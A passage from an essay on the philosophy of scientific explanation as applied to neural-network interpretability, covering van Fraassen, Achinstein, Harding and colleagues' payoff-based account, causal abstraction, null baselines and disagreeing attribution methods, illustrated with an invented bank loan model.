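| No debts, no missed payments | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Debts of 25, no missed payments | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Debts of 40, one missed payment | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

The applicant's debts matter most when she is compared with somebody who has no debts, and her missed payments matter most when she is compared with somebody who owes 25. Compared with the third person, her debts lowered her score. All three rows are correct. If the second row describes a typical accepted applicant, she probably wants that comparison when she asks why the bank accepted other people and not her. Researchers often use a comparison case with every input set to zero by default. With the bank's real inputs, that would compare her with someone who has no income and has spent no time in a job, which she is unlikely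 to have had in mind.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs. Let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the rest come from a reference distribution, such as the records of past applicants. With two inputs, the value for debts is

φ(debts) = ½[v({debts}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({debts, missed}) − v({missed})]

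This is the average of two changes, one from adding her debts before her missed payments and the other from adding them after. If the missing values do not depend on the ones that are kept, the result is 0.004 × (30 − average debts in the reference group). Her debts therefore count against her if the reference group owes less than she does on average, and in her favour if it owes more.

The same methods can explain a language model's choice of words, and F then has to specify the alternatives. Suppose the word "to" adds 2.0 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", while the second "John" adds 0.5 to "Mary" and subtracts 1.5 from "John". If F is the logit of "Mary", "to" gets the highest attribution. If F is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", "to" gets 0 and the second "John" gets 2.0. If F is the probability of "Mary", the contrast is with every other token in the vocabulary.

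Patching every connection separately takes too many runs in a large model, so researchers now combine patching with attribution by estimating the effects from gradients. The version that did best overall in *MIB* applies integrated gradients from the altered input, which serves as the baseline, to the clean input.

### What kind of fact each method can supply

The contrast class does not settle what kind of fact should answer the question. Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability evidence into Judea Pearl's three levels, with a model that refuses some requests as their example. At the first level, a researcher shows a correlation, for example that certain activations predict refusal. At the second, she intervenes on those activations and shows that this changes how often the model refuses. At the third, she asks a counterfactual question about a single case, such as whether a particular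 change would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it answered.

Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few patterns at a time, provide correlational evidence, as do the descriptions that other programs write for those patterns. Activation patching and switching off circuits provide evidence about the effects of interventions. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They classified claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Because researchers often use these verbs loosely, Joshi and colleagues take the result to show unclear language more than unreliable findings.

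For Shapley values, the small technical choice of how to fill in missing inputs can change the relevance relation. Suppose the bank's network ignores postcodes, but people in some postcodes miss more payments. Filling in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones gives the postcode a value of zero, which is right for an engineer asking what the network uses. Drawing them instead from applicants who share the known values usually gives the postcode a nonzero value, because the postcode carries information about missed payments. An auditor looking for unequal outcomes may want that information, but she would be wrong to conclude from it that the network uses the postcode.

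A "causal" answer can cite either whatever produced the output in this run or something without which the output would have been different. When Wang and colleagues blocked the direct route from individual name movers to the output, the preference for "Mary" fell sharply. When they switched off all the name movers at once, it fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The name movers are therefore a good answer in the first sense but a poor one in the second.

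Researchers also explain parts of a network by their function. Wang and colleagues speculate that the two heads that push against the correct name make the model less confident, which reduces its training loss when it is wrong. That would explain why the heads are there, but patching cannot test it because it shows only what the heads do in the trained model. Williams and colleagues likewise define a representation as a component whose function is to encode something, so a researcher who says that a pattern represents postcodes is claiming more than a correlation between the two.

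### Making the question recoverable

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their test procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect a circuit to perform. Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to define the quantity they are estimating and the interventions they allow. To recover the question, a reader needs roughly the following, shown here for Wang's main test.

| What to report | Wang and colleagues' choice |
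|---|---|
| The output and its alternatives | "Mary" against "John", by logit difference |
| The inputs covered | Sentences from 15 templates |
| The contrasting inputs | The same templates with three unrelated names |
| How parts were switched off | Average activations, calculated separately for each template |
| Parts that could appear in the answer | Attention heads, with all other layers left alone |
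| The kind of relevance claimed | The effect of switching heads off |
| Variation between inputs | Not part of the score, which is an average |

Researchers need to justify their list of possible parts as well as state it. Williams and colleagues argue that a network has no single correct division into parts, and that the most useful division depends on what researchers are trying to do.

The question behind the 87% is which attention heads are enough to preserve most of GPT-2 small's average preference for the name that appears once over the name that appears twice. This question is about sentences built from these templates, and it assumes that a name comes next.

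## What makes an explanation good for a particular audience?

An answer can fit its question exactly and still be the wrong thing to tell somebody. The bank's engineer found that a component tracking postcodes had raised the applicant's score. If she tells the applicant only which component was responsible, she answers a clear question correctly, but the applicant still doesn't know what to do. Van Fraassen's tests of an answer don't cover this failure, because none of them depends on what the listener wants to do afterwards.

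### Explaining as an act

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Achinstein begins with the act of explaining and treats an explanation as its product, whereas most theorists define an explanation first and treat giving one to somebody as a further step. On his view, nobody can say what an explanation is, or evaluate one, without referring to the act. In *Peter Achinstein*, a review of his collected essays, Douven (2011) writes that explaining something in this theory means making it understandable to someone. How to do this depends on the person's interests and background knowledge. For example, one listener may need to see a logical connection, while another may need to see a cause.

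The explainer's intention matters too. As Douven describes the theory, people who do not intend to make something understandable have not explained it, even if their words make it clear to everyone. Suppose the engineer mutters "postcode again" over a log file, and the applicant overhears and realises why the bank refused her. She has learned the reason, but the engineer has not explained it. By the same standard, a program that prints attribution scores every night explains nothing unless programs have intentions. An engineer who sends the printout to an auditor to help her understand a refusal may well be explaining it.

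Achinstein calls his theory "illocutionary", a term from the philosopher J. L. Austin for what people do in saying something, such as promising or warning. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, he bases his case against van Fraassen on a definition of what makes a theory of explanation pragmatic, and argues that his own theory meets it. Van Fraassen's theory may seem not to meet it because, once the context has fixed the topic, the contrast class and the relevance relation, his definition of an answer doesn't mention a speaker or a listener any further.

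Achinstein is most concerned with sentences of the form "E is a good explanation of q", which he considers pragmatic in a strong sense. His main example is Rutherford's 1911 explanation of why thin metal foil sends a few alpha particles back the way they came, as Geiger and Marsden had found in 1909. Rutherford proposed that an atom's charge sits in a tiny region at its centre. His paper was a good explanation for physicists who wanted to know what kind of atom could send particles back. The same explanation would be a bad one to read to a child who has never heard of alpha particles.

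Critics have read Achinstein as requiring that explanations also be true, which makes simplified explanations a problem for his theory. An expert may explain the same phenomenon more exactly to a teenager than to a child, and more exactly still to a colleague. Most people would say that the child gained some understanding. A theory that insists on the full truth cannot easily say this, and it implies that the expert was wrong to simplify. A bank would have the same problem with every explanatory letter that an applicant could follow. Other critics think that Achinstein leaves Hempel's distinction between pragmatic and non-pragmatic explanation intact. Douven judges that the theory is no longer influential, largely because of such criticism, and regrets that Achinstein reprinted his essays in 2010 without saying why he still believed the theory.

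The theory also gives no way to calculate how much better one explanation is than another for a given listener. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) object that pragmatic theories have mostly stayed informal. They keep Achinstein's idea of evaluating an explanation as an act of communication, but measure its success by how well the listener's later decisions turn out.

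### What a listener learns from "because"

Harding and colleagues start from Peter Gärdenfors's 1980 proposal that an explanation makes a fact less surprising, given what the listener believed before learning it. In their version of his example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. Her answer is a good explanation if Bob can infer that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. It is a worse one if he knows it rained in Rome all week or already knew about the trip.

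An explanation must do more than reduce surprise. Learning that John Jones takes birth control pills could make his failure to become pregnant less surprising to someone ignorant of biology, but it wouldn't explain it. Harding and colleagues therefore build causation into the meaning of "because". In their account, "FACT because X" is true exactly when X is an actual cause of the fact, which means that X happened and contributed to it. The account works with nearly all of philosophers' rival definitions of an actual cause. It requires only that when two events would each have been enough alone, the definition counts both as causes.

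Suppose Bob knows that Alice tans if she is in Rome and it is sunny there, or if she visits a tanning salon. Rome, sun and salon can combine in eight ways, and she is tanned in five of them. Alice explains her tan by saying, "Because I was in Rome." This is true in only two of the five, since being in Rome contributes nothing without sun. Bob rules out the other three and keeps the relative odds of the remaining two, which differ only in whether she also went to the salon. Both include sun, so he learns that it was sunny even though Alice didn't mention the weather.

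Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already combined actual causes with a listener's beliefs, but they also required an explanation to cite something the listener did not know and to contain nothing superfluous. They measured an explanation's quality by the probability that it explains the fact, given that the explanation is true. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard point out in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation* that this measure could give the highest possible score to an answer the listener considers almost certainly false. They drop both requirements and try to show that when people follow them, they do so because it helps the listener.

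### Goodness as a gain in payoff

The listener has a choice between actions. Each action a has a reward R(a, w), where w is the actual causal situation, including both what happened and what depends on what. The calculation then has four steps:

1. A "literal" listener hears the message m, rules out every situation in which it is false, and chooses an action. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × its expected reward). The larger β is, the more reliably he picks the best action. As β goes to infinity he always does, and he divides his choice evenly between actions that tie.
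2. The speaker predicts how this listener will react to each message and chooses the one that will earn him the most.
3. A "pragmatic" listener knows that the speaker chooses this way. He asks in which situations she would have chosen this message, and updates his beliefs accordingly.
4. The goodness of the message is the reward he can then expect in the actual situation, minus what he could have expected without an explanation.

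In symbols,

Goodness(m, w) = Σₐ π(a | m) R(a, w) − Σₐ π₀(a) R(a, w)

where π(a | m) is the probability that the pragmatic listener takes action a after hearing m, and π₀(a) is the probability that he takes it on his prior beliefs alone. A goodness of 0 means that the explanation made no difference to what he can expect. A negative value means that the speaker should have kept quiet.

The loan case illustrates this, with invented payoffs. Suppose the applicant was refused because of her postcode, not her debt. She considers the two reasons equally likely and can either pay down her debt or contest the decision.

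| Action | If debt was the cause | If the postcode was the cause | Expected at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay down debt | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| Contest | −1 | 6 | 2.5 |

Without an explanation, she pays down her debt, because 4 is more than 2.5. The postcode was the cause, so she gets −2. If somebody tells her "because of the postcode", she contests and gets 6, so the goodness of that answer is 6 − (−2) = 8. If somebody names the internal component instead, she doesn't know which input it responds to. She still pays down her debt and gets −2, so the gain is 0.

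The engineer must instead decide which of two components to repair. A repair is worth 5 if she picks the faulty component and −1 if she picks the other. If each is equally likely to be faulty, she can expect ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2 whichever she picks. An explanation that names the faulty component raises this to 5, a gain of 3. Telling her only that the postcode was the cause gains her 0 if either component could have carried the postcode's effect.

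Both statements are true, and both cite causes of the same refusal. Which one is the better explanation depends on the audience, because the two women have different decisions to make. A follower of Salmon could accept this, since on Harding and colleagues' account the audience affects how good an explanation is, but not whether it is true or whether the facts it cites are causes.

Harding and colleagues read Hanson's road accident in the same way. They think the four speakers are citing parts of one large causal model, rather than using different relevance relations as van Fraassen thought, and that readers guess each speaker's audience from the speaker's occupation. The physician is presumably writing for the police, and the carriage-builder is talking to people who will design the next carriage. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted,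 it would be unhelpful for her to describe internal injuries. Harding and colleagues concede that van Fraassen could also restrict his relevance relation to causes, but he would still need a way to rank them.

This reading also suits the bank's supervisor. She wants to know whether the refusal was acceptable, and causal facts alone can't settle that. But if a rule forbids refusing people because of where they live, her decision whether to penalise the bank depends on whether the postcode was a cause. The rule affects how she values the possible outcomes of her decision, and "because" keeps its causal meaning. The account is less useful if she is still deciding what the rule should be.

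### What the listener would have done anyway

The gain of 8 depends heavily on the applicant's prior beliefs. If p is her probability that debt was the cause, paying it down has an expected value of 12p − 2, and contesting has an expected value of 6 − 7p. Paying is better when p is above 8/19, or about 0.42. An applicant who puts the chance at 0.40 would contest without any explanation. Hearing "because of the postcode" would gain her 0 under the formula, because she would still contest. It would confirm her suspicion, though, and Achinstein could say that it made the refusal understandable to her.

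It can also give no credit to an answer most people would call excellent. Suppose debt really was the cause, and the applicant starts at even odds again. "Because of your debt" is true and relevant, and it identifies what she should change. But she was going to pay down her debt anyway, so the gain is 10 − 10 = 0.

One of Harding and colleagues' examples has this feature. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, whose roof is also thatched, asks why. He knows about the roof and the drought, but he doesn't know whether fires depend on the roof alone, the drought alone, both together or either one. He considers these four possibilities equally likely. Replacing his roof is worth 0. Keeping it is worth 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise. The fire needed both causes. "Because of the thatched roof" and "because of the drought" each rule out one possibility, so they are equally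 informative, but Harding and colleagues argue that the roof is the more useful cause to cite.

That is true only if Bob sometimes makes mistakes. Keeping his roof has an expected value of −0.5 before any explanation, so if he always chose the best action, he would replace it whatever he heard. Harding and colleagues usually let β go to infinity, but here they need a finite value. With β = 1, if Bob takes the answers literally, he replaces his roof 62% of the time without an explanation, 73% after hearing about the roof and 58% after hearing about the drought. The true answer about the drought therefore leaves him slightly worse off than no explanation would.

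An explanation can help a listener even when it repeats something he already knows, if he considers why the speaker chose it. In another of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but he wonders whether Charlie also resents him for forgetting a birthday. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she has time to name only one cause. She replies, "because you were late". Bob already knew that, but he infers that the birthday didn't matter, because Alice would otherwise have mentioned it, and he apologises only for being late. Halpern and Pearl's rule that an explanation must cite something unknown would exclude her answer.

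The same kind of inference can mislead the loan applicant. Suppose she hears only the name of the component and believes that the engineer knows her situation and wants to help. She may reason that if the postcode was the cause, the engineer would have mentioned it so that she would know to contest the decision. If debt was the cause, what the engineer said would hardly matter, since she was going to pay it down anyway. She therefore concludes that the cause was debt. Her payoff is still −2 and the gain is still 0, but she has gone from being unsure of the cause to being certain of the wrong one.

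### When the speaker doesn't know the listener's plans

People often explain things without knowing what the listener will do with the answer. For such cases, Harding and colleagues propose a stand-in decision called a manipulation game. The listener picks one variable other than the fact he is asking about. His choice is scored across many situations that might have arisen, weighted by how probable they are. He wins a point in each situation where changing the variable would change whether the fact holds. A good explanation helps him pick a variable that often wins him points.

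Suppose 10% of houses in Bob's region have thatched roofs and 60% suffer drought, and the two are independent. His average score then depends on how fires start.

| How fires come about | Score for choosing the roof | Score for choosing the drought |
|---|---|---|
| Only when both are present | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Whenever either is present | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If a fire needs both a thatched roof and a drought, changing the roof matters only during a drought, which is 60% of the time. Alice should then cite the roof, the rarer cause. If either is enough, changing whether there is a drought matters whenever the roof is not thatched, which is 90% of the time, so she should cite the drought.

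Harding and colleagues report that this matches a growing number of psychological experiments. People prefer to cite an unusual cause when an outcome needs several causes together, and a usual one when any of them would do. Listeners who know which cause is unusual can infer from the speaker's choice whether the outcome needed all the causes or only one. Harding and colleagues take these results as evidence against van Fraassen's first test, which favours the more probable answer. They also object that his screening-off test would always favour the latest event in a causal chain, while some experiments find that people prefer earlier ones. This objection is weaker, since van Fraassen counts a screening-off fact against an answer only if that fact also answers the question.

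The manipulation game suits the engineer, who can change any component and cares about thousands of applications. It suits the applicant less well, because it averages over other people's situations and treats every variable as equally easy to change. Suppose the network refuses people only if they have both a flagged postcode, which 10% of applicants have, and high debts, which 60% have (the same figures as for the fire). The game then favours citing the postcode. But this applicant has both, so changing either would get her the loan, and she may be able to reduce her debts but not to move house.

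### Choosing the level of detail and the words

A speaker must also choose how general a cause to cite. Harding and colleagues adapt an example in which a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it is scarlet" and "because it is red" are both true, but most people prefer the second. In their version, Alice explains the peck to Bob, who wants to buy more targets and needs to know which colours will work. If she cites scarlet, he will infer that only scarlet works, since otherwise she would have cited something broader. If she cites red, he will infer that crimson also works and blue does not, since otherwise she would have said "because it is coloured".

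"Because of your postcode" leaves the same kind of question open. The network may penalise that one postcode, or every postcode with a high rate of past defaults. An applicant who is about to move house needs to know which, but one who is staying does not. The engineer can answer the question only after testing the component on other postcodes.

Wording matters even when two descriptions pick out the same event. "The short circuit caused the fire" is usually better than "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire". To account for this, Harding and colleagues have the speaker subtract each message's "cost", the effort of producing and understanding it, from its usefulness before she chooses. If effort didn't count, she would have no reason to leave anything out. A thousand-page report containing "The postcode, acting through this component" would gain the applicant 8 and the engineer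 3, the same as that sentence alone.

The cost affects what the speaker chooses but isn't in the formula for goodness. Harding and colleagues also assume that listeners interpret every message correctly, however hard it is. Achinstein's main concern was whether the listener can understand the explanation. In Harding and colleagues' model, this is an input, a number that would have to come from experiments with users.

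### Useful falsehoods and questionable goals

The formula does not require the message to be true. Suppose the applicant still gives debt a probability of one half, but splits the rest equally between her postcode and an error in her employment record. Contesting is worth 6 in either of these two cases, and the other payoffs stay the same. The actual cause was the error. If the engineer falsely blames the postcode, the applicant contests and gains 8, exactly as she would have if the engineer had told the truth.

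Nothing in the speaker's part of the model stops the engineer from doing this either, because she chooses messages only by the actions they lead to. The two messages are equally useful to her, whichever of the two causes is real. An applicant who knew that would learn from "because of the postcode" only that she should contest. Harding and colleagues insist that an explanation is more than a recommendation, because the listener uses causal information to decide. To keep that difference, they would have to restrict the speaker to messages that are true in the actual situation.

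They assume that the explainer has perfect knowledge and cares only about helping the listener, though they say that later work could drop both assumptions. For neural networks the first is doubtful, since different patching and attribution methods can point to different causes. Suppose the applicant thinks debt and postcode are equally likely causes, and knows that the engineer's method names the right one only 55% of the time. On hearing "because of the postcode", she should lower her probability for debt from 50% to 45%. This is still above 42%, so she should keep paying down her debt, and the explanation is useless to her even when it is correct. The second assumption may also fail, because a bank that dislikes appeals has a reason to name the component instead of the postcode.

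The account also takes the listener's goals as given. In one variant of the thatched-roof example, Bob may want his house to burn down so that he can collect the insurance. Harding and colleagues use this variant to show that the roof is the best cause to cite whether or not he wants the fire, because it tells him what his own choice would affect. The explanation scores just as highly under the formula if he is planning fraud. A bank could not use the formula alone to decide what to tell an applicant who wants to know which false entries would get her past the network.

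Payoffs depend on institutions as well as on what people want. If the bank abolished its appeals procedure, the applicant could only pay down her debt or do nothing. With doing nothing counted as 0, the value of the same explanation, "because of the postcode", would fall from 8 to 2. Anyone who thinks people are owed a reason for a refusal even when they cannot appeal will need another standard.

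Harding and colleagues assume that the listener already has every relevant variable in mind and is unsure only about how the variables are connected and what values they take. They acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener had never considered. The assumption is a difficulty for interpretability research because much of what researchers hope to find inside a network is of this kind, such as a feature nobody expected it to have.

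The other difficulty is that many researchers have no particular repair or appeal in mind. The shorter version of the account concedes that extending it to scientific questions that don't inform a concrete decision requires more philosophical work. In the longer version, Harding and colleagues suggest treating a whole scientific community as the listener. They also suggest that a scientist working alone is trying to be able to answer a hypothetical listener with goals like her own. To apply the formula to the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, someone would first have to decide who the listener is and what they would do with the answer.

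## Does relativity to an audience make explanation arbitrary?

If an explanation's merit depends on who receives it and what they want, perhaps anyone can make any explanation good by picking a convenient audience. The best-known version of this charge is Kitcher and Salmon's against van Fraassen. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987, reprinted 1997), they argue that considerations about context cannot solve the traditional problems of explanation by themselves.

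### Kennedy and the stars

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, set out the argument before answering it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. On van Fraassen's theory, a true proposition A is a relevant answer to a why-question if it bears the relevance relation R to the topic and contrast class. It needs no other connection to them.
2. His formal definition of a why-question places no restriction on R.
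3. Anyone can therefore take two truths, A and B, and define a relation that links A to B and links nothing else.
4. A question about B that uses this relation arises as long as the background knowledge K implies B and does not imply that A is false.
5. A is the only relevant answer to that question. So for any two truths, there is a context in which the first is the only explanation of the second.

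Kitcher wrote out the third step in 1989, in a passage that Cani quotes. The contrast class is X = {B, not-B}, and the relation is a list with a single entry, R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}. If B is the fact that the bank's network gave the applicant 0.23, and A is the fact that the bank's front door is green, then the color of the door explains the score.

Kitcher and Salmon's main example uses a relation that some people actually have in mind. Somebody asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and wants an answer that appeals to astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets seems to qualify, and astrological theory may even predict the date. Kitcher and Salmon think that anyone who accepts twentieth-century science should reject this question, and that van Fraassen has no way to reject it.

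They conclude that he must either leave R unrestricted and accept an "anything goes" theory of explanation, or restrict R and admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what people observe, which his philosophy of science denies.

### Accepted science as a filter

Alan Richardson replied in a 1992 talk, published in 1995, that the argument misreads van Fraassen, and Lloyd and Anderson agree. They quote a rule from his book that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context then determines which of the scientifically relevant factors are explanatorily relevant. Neither astral influence nor Kitcher's one-entry list meets the scientific requirement. Kitcher and Salmon had quoted the rule too, but they applied it only to answers, where it has little effect because the description of the sky is true and compatible with everything in K.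 Lloyd and Anderson call this a logical error, since nobody has to evaluate answers to a question they should reject.

Van Fraassen's text gives Kitcher and Salmon more support than this reply suggests. In his example of the warped conductor, he writes that a request for the events leading up to the damage allows even "spells cast by witches" as relevant, because the evaluation of answers comes later. His tests for evaluating answers therefore have to rule out the silly ones. They would rule out the green door, since learning its colour does not change the odds of any score. But he lets context determine which part of K goes into that calculation, so someone could try to defend a silly answer by selecting a suitable part. The rule used by Richardson and by Lloyd and Anderson is a better defence, although van Fraassen did not include it in his formal definition.

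Lloyd and Anderson illustrate the rule with a study of smoking and lung cancer. Only one person in a certain group developed the disease, and Bill wants to know what in that person's smoking history explains it. Jane accepts a medical theory on which smoking matters, so she answers that the person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick is convinced that smoking is irrelevant. If his only ground is a tarot reading, he cannot reject Bill's question and can at most say that he doesn't know the answer. He may reject it if he justifiably holds a scientific theory that excludes smoking as a factor. Neither Bill's interest nor Dick's conviction determines whether smoking is relevant.

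Cani accepts that this defence lets the stars explain Kennedy's death to people whose accepted knowledge includes an astrological theory. A realist will want to add that these people are mistaken about what explains what. Lloyd and Anderson answer that we can find out which relations are objective only through current theories. Even someone who believes in an "ideal explanatory text", Peter Railton's name for a complete account of everything relevant to an event, would have to accept, reject and grade explanations by the same theories that van Fraassen uses. They conclude that the two sides disagree about realism and that the practice of explanation cannot settle that disagreement.

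### What the filter leaves undecided

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this reply plausible but "rather deflationary". On this view, an explanation is scientific if it uses claims and relevance relations that current science approves. That doesn't help when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything, as interpretability researchers do. Two of them can accept every measurement of the circuit that chooses "Mary" over "John" and still disagree about whether it explains the choice, because one requires only that the circuit reproduce the behaviour and the other also requires its intermediate steps to match the network's. The Encyclopedia also gives van Fraassen an answer, which is that it is unfair to blame him for lacking a theory with a stricter relevance relation if nobody can produce a defensible one.

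The dispute is about whether an audience's interests can affect what counts as an explanation once the question is completely stated, not about the harmless relativity that arises when people ask about different things. When the question is about the date of Kennedy's death, van Fraassen's rule implies that a reader's interest in astrology cannot make the stars explain it, because interests only select among factors that have already passed the scientific test.

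So the defence needs a science that identifies which factors are relevant. Medical researchers accept smoking as a factor in lung cancer, and physics doesn't include astral influence. Researchers have no comparable list of factors for neural networks, because they still disagree about what the parts of a network are and how those parts carry information. Kitcher and Salmon's charge is therefore harder to dismiss for networks than in the Kennedy example.

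### An algorithm for every network

Causal abstraction looks like the sort of objective relation that Kitcher and Salmon wanted. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm to explain what a network does, and the algorithm counts as correct if it predicts what happens when somebody intervenes on the network. The accuracy of those predictions doesn't depend on who asked for the explanation.

To run the test, the researcher needs an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The map turns one layer's activations into a new list of the same length, in which certain positions stand for one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher replaces the values at those positions with the values they have for a different input, translates the list back into activations, and lets the network finish its computation. Interchange-intervention accuracy is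 the proportion of these swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be as complicated as one likes, then almost any algorithm that solves a task fits almost any network that solves it. An invented version of the bank's network shows what this means. Suppose it refuses people only if they have both a flagged postcode and high debts. Here are two algorithms that make the same decisions:

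| Algorithm | Value it stores | When it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Whether debts are high | Debts are high and the postcode is flagged |
| Match | Whether the two facts match (both true or both false) | They match and the postcode is flagged |

The engineer runs an applicant with a flagged postcode and low debts, then swaps in the stored value from another applicant with an unflagged postcode and low debts. Under the debt algorithm, the value is still "not high" and the network should accept. Under the match algorithm, the value is now "match", because the second applicant has neither a flagged postcode nor high debts, and the network should refuse.

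The engineer also chooses the alignment map, and if her choice is unrestricted, the experiment cannot rule out either algorithm. For each algorithm, debt or match, she can find a map under which every swap comes out as that algorithm predicts. Roughly, this is possible because different applicants produce different activations, so a map can preserve which applicant supplied each part of the mixed list. It then only has to send each mixture back to activations that make the network give the predicted output.

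The proof relies on five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign to the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

It also covers only swaps whose values come from running the network on actual inputs, possibly with earlier swaps of the same kind. Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable but acknowledge that the second and third fail in some settings.

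A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They compared maps that use the neurons as they are, linear maps, and non-linear maps made from small reversible networks. In their first task, a network receives four groups of numbers and must determine whether the first two groups are equal to each other exactly when the last two are. With linear maps, two of the three algorithms they tested fitted the early layers of a trained network well and the third layer much worse, which seems to show where the network stores the relevant information. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. The most complex map even scored over 80% on networks with random weights. The remaining algorithm, which copies the first group of numbers, stayed near 50% with every map. They suspect that their non-linear map was too small for it.

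They also used the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", with language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm stores the order in which the two names appear and uses it to pick one. The two smallest models never learned the task, but a non-linear map aligned the algorithm with them, and the fit was perfect when their weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start. An algorithm cannot explain how a model solves a task that the model cannot solve, so in these cases the fit must come from the map.

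Limiting the maps removes much of this freedom. The linear map's score rose roughly as the largest model's own performance improved, and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps on these grounds. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the map had also learned part of the task. Other researchers have also found information that networks store non-linearly.

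Testing on new cases is a stronger constraint because it does not require a theory of how networks store information. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its score was low. But the new cases have to differ in the right way, since their maps did well on unseen examples when the training and test sentences could share names. The question being asked helps determine how the cases should differ, because someone who asks how the model chooses between names in general is also asking about names the map has never seen.

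### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out parts of the salmon's brain that supposedly predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the reviews' sentiment with some success, even though the model had learned nothing about sentiment.

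A standard correction for multiple tests should remove the chance correlations. It does not help with results that are far better than chance but no better than those from a network with random weights. Such results are common because random weights still pass on information about the input. The bank's network receives the postcode directly, so a probe could probably recover it from the activations even without training the network. The probe's success would show that the activations contain the postcode, but would not show whether the network uses it.

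Explanations that persuade by their looks are at particular risk. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that an output supposedly depends on. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps could still look plausible after the network's weights had been randomised. A pragmatic theory that judged explanations by the audience's satisfaction would have to approve of such maps for anyone who wanted only a convincing picture. Van Fraassen's and Achinstein's theories do not judge explanations that way.

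The remedy is a null baseline, in which the researcher runs the same analysis on networks that lack whatever she claims to have found. Suppose the engineer's probe recovers postcodes from the trained network with 90% accuracy. If it does about as well on versions with random weights, she has learned nothing about the effects of training. If the trained network beats all of 20 random versions, a result that extreme would occur by chance with probability at most 1/21, or about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that such comparisons eliminated some false discoveries from probes and substantially reduced the remaining effects. They would also have exposed the problem with the non-linear maps, since a score of 100% on a trained model means little when a random model also scores 100%.

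The right baseline depends on the claim. To test a claim that one block of the network does something special, a researcher can randomise that block and keep the rest. If the claim is that a pattern appears late in training, the researcher can compare the finished network with a partly trained copy. Passing such a test is "a low bar", because a finding can depend on training and still be a poor explanation.

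### When attribution methods disagree

Feature attribution methods often rank the inputs to the same prediction differently, which Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. A different baseline or output can account for some of this, but the methods can also disagree when both are the same. Suppose the bank's score were

score = 0.05 + 0.01 × d² × m

where d is debts in tens of thousands of euros and m is the number of missed payments. The applicant has d = 3 and m = 2, so she scores 0.23. Someone with no debts and no missed payments scores 0.05. Three methods explain the difference of 0.18 as follows:

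| Method | Debts | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Set one input to zero and keep the other | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Shapley values | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12 | 0.06 |

All three calculations are correct. Setting one input to zero shows how far the score would fall if the applicant got rid of only her debts or only her missed payments, and either change would bring it down to 0.05. Shapley values split the 0.18 equally between the two inputs, while integrated gradients assign two thirds to debts because the formula squares that input.

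An applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan should use the top row. She might wrongly conclude from the other rows that clearing her debts would leave her with a score of 0.14 or 0.11. Her question determines which method she needs, provided it specifies the change she has in mind.

It does not help someone who asks how much of the 0.18 is "really" due to her debts. Debts and missed payments raise the score only when both are present. Each method divides this joint effect by its own rule, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one division. On van Fraassen's account, the engineer can reject the question, because what she knows about the formula implies that no such share exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites general proofs that no attribution method can have all the properties people intuitively want across broad classes of models.

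Some disagreement between explanations is a defect. Researchers have constructed inputs that keep the network's output the same but change the attribution in almost any way they choose. If nothing the audience asked about has changed, differences between their questions can't justify the different attributions.

### How much of the objection survives

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general way to separate what people may choose from what they have to discover. A researcher first specifies three things: a set of questions about the network, weighted by importance; a class of admissible explanations, such as circuits or linear maps; and a measure of error. Each candidate explanation e then has an average error

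L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

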